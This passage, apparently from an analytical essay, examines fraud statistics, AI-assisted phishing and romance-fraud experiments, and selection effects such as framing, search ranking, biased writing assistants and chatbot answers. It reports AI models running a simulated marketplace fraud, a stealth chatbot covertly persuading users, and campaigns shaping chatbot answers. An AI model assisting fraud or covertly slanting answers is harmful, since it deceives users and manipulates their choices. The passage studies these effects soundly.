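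The benefit disappears when both systems have the same bias. Competing companies are unlikely to promote the same product, but their models may have learned the same falsehood from the same websites, and the companies may want the same laws. Velez and colleagues studied basic income partly because AI companies might favour policies that address the disruption AI causes. On such a policy, a second chatbot's agreement could make a user more confident without being independent evidence.

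People can also trust an adviser only on subjects where it has proved reliable. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, students preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. If people divide their trust this way, a chatbot's success with spreadsheets would not make them trust its political opinions more. But the same paper cites research in which older children preferred voice assistants for facts and people for personal information, and their preferences were unrelated to how much they thought each one knew. The boundary may also shift with use. After five days of talking to a chatbot about their relationships, participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

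Trusting a source only on certain subjects can't protect people from its errors on those subjects. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had seen the system succeed at the same task on which it later misled them.

### The missing long-run study

The longest of these experiments gave people four weeks to get used to a chatbot before it tried to influence them. The experiment that varied the AI's track record most carefully lasted a single session. Nobody has yet followed people who rely on one adviser for a year or more and measured whether they catch its errors.

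Such a study could give people a chatbot for their own questions and randomly vary how long they used it before the first planted error. The errors would have to be harmless, such as a wrong date in an answer about history, and the researchers would correct them at the end. Some participants would get errors scattered across all subjects, and others would get the same number on one subject. The researchers could record how often people looked up an answer, which would show whether they stopped checking as the chatbot's record of correct answers grew and whether they noticed when the errors were all on one subject. They could then reveal one error to some participants and count how many correct answers it took before those people stopped checking again.

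## What fraud victims show about the limits of vigilance

Fraud offers some evidence of what happens when an adviser earns people's trust over weeks or months and then exploits it. It is also a hard case for the protection argument. According to the demand-side account, people mainly hold false beliefs that do them little harm, but fraud victims are deceived even though they can lose their life savings and so have strong reasons to be careful.

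### Reported and unreported losses

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports from consumers in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to its report *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives losses of $20.9 billion from about a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which also takes complaints from businesses. Some losses appear in both totals because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's centre.

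Only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints, according to a 2021 study by Keith Anderson cited by the FTC. Adjusting for unreported fraud, the agency estimates that fraud cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a lower estimate for 2025. Such estimates depend heavily on how often people report large losses. If victims who lose $100,000 complain far more often than those who lose $50, multiplying all reported losses by the same factor will exaggerate the total.

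Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking a sample of people directly. In a 2017 FTC survey, about 16% of American adults, or 40 million people, said they had experienced at least one of the frauds it covered in the past year. FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis* gives a congressional committee's figure of about 15 million victims in 2025, or roughly one American in 23. The two figures probably cover different things, since the FTC's survey included purchases such as weight-loss products that didn't work. Surveys also miss victims who are too ashamed to answer honestly or don't know they were defrauded.

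### Why most attempts fail and fraud still pays

A vigilance theorist can reply that these numbers say little about how easily people are fooled, because fraudsters contact so many of them. Suppose a message reaches a million people and only one in 10,000 pays. Then 99.99% of them have resisted, and the fraudster still has

1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 victims.

In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a similar argument to explain why many fraudulent emails contain implausible stories, often about a fortune stuck in Nigeria. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes work, and most of those people will back out before they pay. An absurd story puts off wary readers at once, which leaves the fraudster with the people most likely to pay.

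Suppose that 100 of the million recipients would eventually pay $2,000 each, and that dealing with each reply costs the fraudster $20 in time.

| | Plausible message | Implausible message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 90 | 60 |
| Replies from people who won't | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Income | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of handling replies | $1,001,800 | $21,200 |
| Profit or loss | −$821,800 | $98,800 |

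The plausible message attracts more victims but loses money, because so many people who won't fall for the fraud also reply. If Herley is right, fraudsters send absurd emails because most people are vigilant, so the emails aren't evidence that people in general are gullible. His argument is a theoretical model, though, and some fraudsters may simply copy messages that others have used.

There is better evidence that fraudsters screen people once a conversation has begun. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which workers befriend or court strangers online and then steer them into fake investments. Most were low-level workers, many of them forced into the job by traffickers. Workers looked for people who had money and seemed lonely and trusting, and dropped those who kept expressing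 doubts. Vigilance protected the people they dropped but left the workers more time for other targets.

### Frauds that pass the checks

Crude mass messages account for little of the money that people report losing. Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints gives a rough idea of how much each kind of fraud takes from a victim:

| Crime type | Complaints in 2025 | Losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
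| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain information or access, so it may also be the first step in a fraud that the FBI records under another category.

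Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone took $7.2 billion. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers spent weeks or months building a relationship before steering the victim to an investment site, which displayed fake profits and often paid out small withdrawals. A careful investor might test the site with a small withdrawal before risking more, and the site would often pass. The fraudsters let the victim's trust grow to exploit it later, as the speaker does in Sobel's model.

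The FBI notified 3,780 people in 2025 that they were victims of such frauds, and 78% of them hadn't known. One was about to take $750,000 out of a retirement account. The high share who hadn't known fits Levine's theory that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. But victims who had already realized they were being defrauded would often have stopped sending money, so the FBI may have been more likely to find those who were still unaware.

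Impersonators exploit trust that a real institution has earned. In March 2025 an elderly Missouri resident who was buying a property received an email, apparently from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million. The buyer expected to pay and had good reason to trust the company, so checking whether the message was plausible would have revealed little. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Banks stopped both payments only because the victims or officials reported the fraud in time.

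People's caution also varies with the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers sent people harmless imitations of phishing emails. In one, with 7,225 undergraduates, 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. In another, with about 62,000 employees of a British public body, signs of authority raised click rates more than signs of urgency did. An average click rate can therefore understate how many people a particular message would fool.

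### Who becomes a victim

Older Americans report fraud to the FBI at about the same rate as other adults, although many people think of fraud victims as old or unintelligent. People aged 60 and over make up nearly a third of American adults, and they filed about 31% of the fraud complaints from adults who gave their age. Their average loss across all complaints was $38,500, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties, probably in part because they have more savings to lose. If older victims are more or less willing to report fraud than younger ones, these complaints misrepresent how often older people are defrauded.

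Education doesn't reliably protect people either. A 2006 study for an American investor education foundation found that victims of investment fraud scored higher on financial literacy than non-victims. In 2011 AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that investment fraud victims tended to be men with above-average education and income, while lottery fraud victims tended to have less of both. These findings show that no single profile describes all victims, but they don't show that education makes people easier to deceive, because people with money to invest receive more investment offers. Stephen Greenspan, a psychologist who wrote a book on gullibility, lost part of his retirement savings in Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed around the time the book came out.

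In 2009 Stephen Lea and colleagues at the University of Exeter reported that victims often put more effort into analysing a fraudulent offer than non-victims did, and often knew more about the subject. Some didn't fully believe the claim but saw replying as a gamble with long odds. Others kept the offer secret, apparently because they suspected that family or friends would talk them out of it. These victims seem to have had doubts and acted anyway, so being better at spotting fraud might not have protected them.

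Isolation also seems to matter. The FINRA Foundation and two partners surveyed 1,408 people who had reported fraud to the Better Business Bureau. Nearly half had not engaged with the fraudster, and about a quarter had lost money. Those who lost money were more likely to have had nobody to discuss the offer with. This is only a correlation, but another person could help because they may know something the victim doesn't and have no relationship with the fraudster to protect.

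Most older people are no easier to defraud than anyone else, but cognitive decline can make some of them more vulnerable. Patricia Boyle and colleagues (2019) followed 935 older adults without dementia and found that those who were less wary of scams were more likely to develop it later.

### What AI makes cheaper

The frauds that take the most from each victim usually need long personal conversations, which limits how many people a fraudster can deceive at once. Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of one operation in Myanmar and found that 87% of its about 300 workers spent their time finding targets and building trust with them, mostly by text.

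AI could make these conversations cheap enough to reverse Herley's result. If each reply in the earlier example costs the fraudster ten cents instead of $20, the plausible message earns about $175,000 and the implausible one about $120,000. The plausible message earns more once a reply costs less than about $1.22. Fraudsters would then have no reason to deter wary readers with an absurd story, and readers would lose one of the most noticeable signs of fraud.

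Romance-baiting operations have begun to make this change. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used it daily, mainly to translate messages and draft replies. None described an AI running the whole fraud. They said forced labour was still cheaper, and that their managers kept the final stage, where victims hand over large sums, for experienced people.

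AI companies could limit such uses by training their models to refuse, but many models don't refuse. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ten models would run a marketplace fraud in 1,200 simulated conversations. Eight ran it almost every time, and only Grok always refused. When a model went along with the fraud, the buyer paid 73% of the time. The buyers were also AI models, so this figure doesn't measure how often people would pay.

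### Experiments on phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested AI-written emails on 101 people recruited mainly around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25:

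| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI's emails did much better than ordinary spam, but the groups were too small to show that they did as well as the experts' emails. The true difference between the two could be more than 20 points in either direction. It is clearer that automation saved labour, since researching and writing an email to one person took about 34 minutes by hand, while the automated version cost about four cents.

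Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a far larger test on 7,741 university employees (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). The university had warned them to expect imitation phishing and sent them training material.

| Email | Number delivered | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
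| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | about 10% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but they compare different groups of employees. Only employees with information about them online could receive a personalised email, whereas most generic emails went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to some employees who had information online, and about 5% to 7% of them clicked. By that comparison, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

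In this study, unlike the first, the human writer did much better than the AI. Only 24 people clicked on the human writer's emails, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Czybik and colleagues used freely available models on their own hardware, and stronger models might have narrowed the gap. The AI was still far cheaper. Its emails cost three cents each and had a 10% click rate, so each click cost about 30 cents. The human writer spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click.

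Neither study measured how often people lost money. Someone who clicks a link may still leave when the page asks for a password or payment, and many participants in the first study clicked because the email offered relevant research work. The click rates therefore show only how often a message gets past a first check.

### A week of conversation with an AI

Gressel and colleagues came closer to measuring how well AI can build the trust that romance fraud depends on. They asked participants to text two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants thought both partners were people, but one was an AI. Both partners followed a similar plan for building a friendship, based on real frauds but without any romance. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

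Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They rated the AI as more trustworthy overall than the human partner (p = 0.007), and 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human. They also sent most of their messages to the AI, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive".

Those percentages represent ten and four of the 22 participants. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool for the AI and a puzzle game for the human, so some people may have preferred one app. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who may have been less persuasive than professional fraudsters. The study shows that an AI can pass as a human friend for a week and earn at least as much trust as a human novice, but not how many people would give such a friend their savings.

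### How much fraud already involves AI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The true share could be higher, because many victims can't tell that a fraudster used AI, though others may suspect AI where there was none. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much AI increased losses, since some of these frauds would have succeeded without it.

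Larger figures often rest on assumptions. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud took $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to assume that victims under-report AI fraud at the same rate as other online crime. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but they modelled those profits rather than observed them. Security companies also have a commercial interest in the threat. Barracuda Networks, which sells email protection, links personalised phishing to 66% of data breaches, a figure that Czybik and colleagues repeat in their introduction.

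According to the FTC, 38% of people who reported fraud in 2024 had lost money, up from 27% in 2023. Fraud may have become more convincing, with or without AI, but the share would also have risen if people who spotted a fraud before losing money had become less likely to report it.

AI may also help people avoid fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven models with 1,201 people as advisers to investors. The human advisers endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while the models never did, even when investors were already keen to invest. A chatbot could therefore give an isolated person a second opinion, provided they think to ask. Automatic filters don't depend on the victim becoming suspicious, but when Gressel and colleagues tried three of them on romance-baiting conversations, the filters detected none. Most of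 what a fraudster writes in the early weeks is ordinary friendly conversation.

### Low average susceptibility and large individual losses

A small share of victims accounts for much of the money lost to fraud. In 2025, about 6% of the FBI's complainants aged 60 and over (12,444 people) lost more than $100,000. Quartz (2026) reports that losses of at least $100,000 made up 68% of the money this age group reported losing in 2024.

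Experiments that measure average persuasion would probably miss these victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 would lose $20,000 to a particular fraud. Among a million people, 100 victims would lose $2 million in total, but the average loss would be only $2 per person. The chance that an experiment with 1,000 participants would include even one of the victims is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

The protection argument is therefore more reassuring about elections than about fraud. A campaign that persuades one voter in 10,000 will rarely change the result, whereas a fraudster with the same success rate can ruin 100 people for every million contacted. AI could add to the number of victims just by reaching more people, as McKenna argues about persuasion in general.

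## Influence through selection, framing and ranking

A newspaper, search engine or chatbot can influence people without telling them anything false, through what it shows them and in what order. Vigilance involves assessing claims and the people who make them, so a vigilant person may find nothing to object to when every claim is true. By contrast, a fraudster who displays fake profits makes a false claim that a wary investor could check.

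These selection effects take three main forms. Agenda setting changes which issues people think are important. Framing changes which considerations come to mind when they think about an issue. Ranking changes which options or sources get their attention.

A small example shows how this could change a vote. Suppose a voter rates two candidates from 0 to 10 on two issues:

| | Economy | Crime |
|---|---|---|
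| Candidate A | 8 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 5 | 7 |

If the voter gives the economy 70% of the weight and crime 30%, A scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 and B scores 5.6. If weeks of news about crime reverse those weights, A falls to 5.2 and B rises to 6.4. The voter now prefers B, although their opinion of each candidate on each issue has not changed.

### Agenda setting

During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they thought the main issues were, and measured how much the news media covered each issue. In 1972 they reported a correlation of 0.97 between the coverage and the voters' views of what mattered. The correlation can't show that coverage caused the concern, because editors may cover what people already care about.

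Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested this by editing the news. In one experiment, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched television newscasts over several days, and the researchers added stories about weaknesses in American defence to some of the newscasts. Among those who saw these stories, defence rose from sixth to second in importance among national problems. They also found that after viewers saw more news about an issue, they gave it more weight in judging the president.

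Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) ran a similar test on real news. They recruited 48 mostly small media outlets and had groups of them publish stories on an agreed subject, such as immigration, in weeks chosen at random. Twitter users wrote about 13,000 extra posts on the broader policy area in the week of publication, equal to 63% of a normal day's discussion, or a rise of about 9% over the whole week. That is still a large effect for a few small outlets. The experiment mainly shows what people talked about, which is closer to attention than to opinion.

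A chatbot's home page can also direct users' attention. Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested topics to their chatbot's home page. They estimate that without these additions, the chatbot would have needed 11 more weeks to mention basic income to as many people. The estimate compares periods before and after the change, not randomly assigned groups, so other events may have contributed to the difference.

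### Framing

In some framing experiments, only the wording of the options differs. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that option, only 22% chose it.

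Political framing usually emphasises one real consideration over another. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) reported an experiment that asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence. Both considerations are relevant and neither wording is false, so plausibility checking gives people no reason to reject either wording.

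### Ballots and search results

The order of names on a ballot can affect how people vote. California draws the order at random, which makes the effect easier to study. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) analysed its statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first had no detectable effect for major-party candidates in general elections, but it increased their vote share by one to three percentage points in primaries and that of candidates in nonpartisan races by about three. As with campaign contact, the effect was larger where voters could not use party labels to choose between candidates.

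Search engines rank sources, and people mostly read the ones at the top. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks, 32.5% went to the first result and 91.5% to the first page. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of results could change votes in five experiments published in 2015, which Epstein later included in US Senate testimony (Epstein, 2023). They called the result the search engine manipulation effect.

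In the first three experiments, 306 people in the San Diego area read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election whom few of them had heard of. They then had up to 15 minutes to use an imitation search engine, which offered everyone the same 30 real web pages but in different orders. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

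The fourth experiment repeated this online with 2,100 Americans:

| Candidate favoured by the ranking | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Gillard | 45% | 70% |
| Abbott | 45% | 33% |
| Neither | 48% | 54% |

After searching, the two biased groups differed from the control group by 16 and 21 points. To hide the bias, the researchers had moved one page supporting the other candidate up to third place. Only 8.6% of participants in the biased groups showed any awareness of the bias. That is probably an underestimate, because the researchers asked participants only whether anything about the results had bothered them.

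The effect was much smaller in the fifth experiment, which took place during India's 2014 election with 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well.

### How many voters moved

Epstein and Robertson reported shifts of 37.1% in the large American experiment and 10.6% in India, but these numbers are easy to misread. In the American experiment, the number of people choosing the candidate their ranking favoured rose from 701 to 961, which is an increase of

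(961 − 701) / 701 ≈ 37.1%.

The net gain of 260 was only 19% of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups. The equivalent figure in India was 3.6%.

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure adds up shifts towards rival candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. For India, Zweig instead estimates that between 2% and 4% of participants moved, depending on the candidate.

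The objection shows that the researchers were wrong to describe their measure as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed. But it does less damage to their formula for elections with two candidates. They estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided and the measured shift. Suppose 1,000 people vote, all of them are online, and 100 are undecided and evenly split. A shift of 20% gives the favoured candidate 60 of them instead of 50 and leaves the rival with 40. Only ten people have switched, but the margin has changed by 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate. The formula gives the same answer:

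1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

More seriously, the researchers got their 20% figure (19.8%, for India) by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They reasoned that a search company could avoid showing biased results to such people. Their often-quoted figure of 80% is for one group in the American experiment, moderate Republicans. Zweig points out that comparing many small groups will produce some extreme results by chance.

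Real elections also give voters more protection than these experiments did. Voters see rival campaigns, search more than once and choose their own search terms. They may know the candidates too. In the American experiment, the shift was 38.7% among people unfamiliar with the candidates and 19.3% among the others. Epstein and Robertson measured opinions immediately after the search and acknowledge that the effect might not last. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that shifts grow when people see more content with the same bias, but that doesn't establish whether the shifts would last until election day.

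Epstein claims in an article for ProMarket that Google has probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. He had noted in a 2015 paper that nearly a quarter of national elections are won by less than 3%. That figure indicates how many elections a strong enough bias in search rankings might change. To show that Google had decided them, he would also need evidence that its rankings favoured the winners and that voters' preferences shifted as much as those of his participants.

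The basic laboratory effect has replicated well, though mostly in work by the same researchers. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a shift of 39.0% using candidates from Britain's 2015 election. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested only people without strong opinions and found shifts of 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. The 25.0% shift was a net gain of 31 people out of 246.

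### Why the top results matter

People might give more weight to whatever they read first, or they might read more pages from the side ranked higher. In the experiments by Epstein and Robertson, the first page of results came mostly or entirely from one side, so either could explain their findings.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, separated the two. They showed 364 people ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist, with five results supporting each side, and varied only the order. Most participants changed their opinions at least slightly, but a strongly biased order changed them no more than a nearly balanced one. The main test measured how far opinions moved but not in which direction, so it could have missed an order that affected the direction of the change but not its size. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information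 Retrieval* (2024) also supports the idea that reading matters, because biased rankings predicted changes of opinion only when people had opened at least one result.

If this explanation is right, people may be evaluating each page sensibly. They make the same kind of mistake as the manager in the theft example, who drew a reasonable conclusion from true facts without asking which facts were missing. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* suggests why searchers don't ask this. Most searches are for simple facts, such as a state capital, and the top result is usually right, so people learn to trust it. They then extend this trust to questions that have no single correct answer.

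Search engines sometimes display one highlighted answer above the links. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such answers on 182 people without strong opinions on the topic they saw, which was school uniforms, intellectual property or obesity. The links below the answer alternated between the two sides. On a seven-point scale, opinions moved 0.55 points towards support when the answer was in favour and 0.28 points towards opposition when it was against. The difference between the groups was 0.70 SD. Participants could see short extracts from the results, but only 17.6% opened any, so few read the other side in full.

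*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* found a similar result for voting intentions. A biased answer above unbiased search results produced a shift of 38.6% on the same measure that Epstein and Robertson used.

### Writing assistants

An AI can also influence people through the words it suggests as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions leaned towards one answer. Their posts moved in that direction, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

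Later experiments extended this to more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 participants, most of whom did not notice the suggestions were biased. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed opinions more than prewritten arguments did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change.

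The researchers think this happens because people are effectively writing the biased views themselves. That would fit the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, in which participants favoured an arbitrary number once they believed it was their own earlier answer. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence may likewise stop treating it as someone else's advice. But people may also want their survey answers to match what they have just written, in which case some of the change might soon disappear.

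These suggestions can contain claims the writer could dispute, so their influence does not come from selection alone. But they also affect which arguments come to mind first, and a writer in a hurry may not look for others.

### Campaigns and chatbot answers

Chatbots can combine all these forms of influence in one answer. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model can act as a "choice architect", shaping which options a user seems to have and how those options are framed. The stealth chatbot in the eight-week field experiment had to wait for an opportunity to persuade, but a company could slant the facts its chatbot selects in answer to any question.

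People outside the company can influence that selection too. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes campaigns competing to have chatbots recommend their candidates when voters ask who is best on an issue. McQue reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and that about 42% of those users, or roughly one in five adults overall, search for information with them.

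One of these candidates, Dustin Lloyd, ran in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that chatbots at first gave only basic information about him and left out his focus on small businesses. Lloyd published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots later included this material in their answers.

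Jordan Haines, technology chief of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes the work of the team Haines leads, which is behind a tool called CampSight, so this judgement may not be disinterested.

Lloyd's change may well have helped voters by replacing a thin answer with a fuller one. But voters who read a candidate's website know who wrote it and can allow for the candidate's motive. If a chatbot repeats the same material in its own words, they may take it for a neutral assessment. The risk is probably greatest in minor contests, where chatbots have few other sources. The reporting shows that campaigns can change chatbots' answers, but not whether those answers changed any votes.

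### Attention, attitudes and votes

Much of the disagreement about selection effects comes from treating different outcomes as if they were the same:

| Outcome | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Clicks on search results, Twitter posts in the experiment by King and colleagues |
| Judgements of importance | Iyengar and Kinder's newscasts |
| Attitudes | The hate-group question, Draws and colleagues, Bink and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues |
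| Hypothetical choices | Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the search experiments on Australian and British elections |
| Voting intentions in a current election | Epstein and Robertson's experiment in India |
| Actual votes | Ho and Imai's study of ballot order |

The largest effects were on choices that had no consequences, often about unfamiliar people. The effects on voting intentions in India and on actual votes were much smaller. Ballot order is a weaker influence than a page of one-sided articles, so a biased search engine might affect votes more than ballot order does. But a 37% shift in an experiment is not a good forecast for an election.

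### Whether selection effects escape vigilance

People can resist a frame that contains nothing false if they don't trust its source. James Druckman (2001) gave participants an article about a hate group's rally that emphasised either free speech or public safety. The framing changed opinions when the article seemed to come from The New York Times, but not when it seemed to come from the National Enquirer, a tabloid. Checking the source offers less protection against a chatbot that people consider neutral.

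Hearing rival frames also helps people resist framing. When Sniderman and Theriault gave people both sides of an issue, most chose the side that fitted their own values. Druckman (2004) found that hearing the opposite frame largely removed the framing effect in problems like the one about the disease. In later experiments by Dennis Chong and Druckman, however, strong frames beat weak ones even when people heard the weak one more often. When the experiments presented two rival frames weeks apart, people tended to follow the more recent one. For a voter who consults a chatbot on election day, the most recent frame would often be the chatbot's.

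Even children notice omissions when they know what is missing. Hyowon Gweon and colleagues (2014) let six- and seven-year-olds explore a toy, then showed them a teacher demonstrating only one of its four functions. The children rated this teacher lower than one who demonstrated the only function of a simpler toy. They also explored the next toy more thoroughly when the teacher who had left out functions demonstrated it. This vigilance towards selection depended on the children already knowing about the other three functions. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar candidate doesn't know what the answer leaves out.

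Warnings have had mixed results. When Epstein and colleagues placed a notice above the search results that named the candidate the results favoured, the shift towards that candidate fell from 39.0% to 22.1%. When they marked each result with the candidate it favoured, the shift fell to 13.8% and people read more of the lower-ranked pages. Without a notice, the few people who spotted the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than everyone else. They may have thought that a candidate with so many favourable pages must be better.

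The warnings about writing assistants may have failed because they gave people nothing else to consult. A searcher who learns that the top results favour Cameron can scroll down to pages that favour Miliband, while a writer who distrusts a suggestion has to think of the opposing argument without help. Nobody has compared the two kinds of warning directly, so this explanation is a guess.

A chatbot's single answer makes this problem worse by removing rival sources from view. Suppose six of the ten best pages on a question support one side and four support the other. Someone who opens three at random has a

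1 − (6 × 5 × 4) / (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 83%

chance of reading at least one page from the smaller side. If a biased ranking puts the other six first and the person opens the top three, the chance is zero, but the remaining titles are still there to suggest that people disagree. A chatbot's answer that reports only the majority view may not give even that hint.

The company could just as easily have its chatbot present both sides in every answer, which would show users more disagreement than most would find by opening links. Users can also ask for the best case against an answer, but they will only think to do so if they suspect something is missing.
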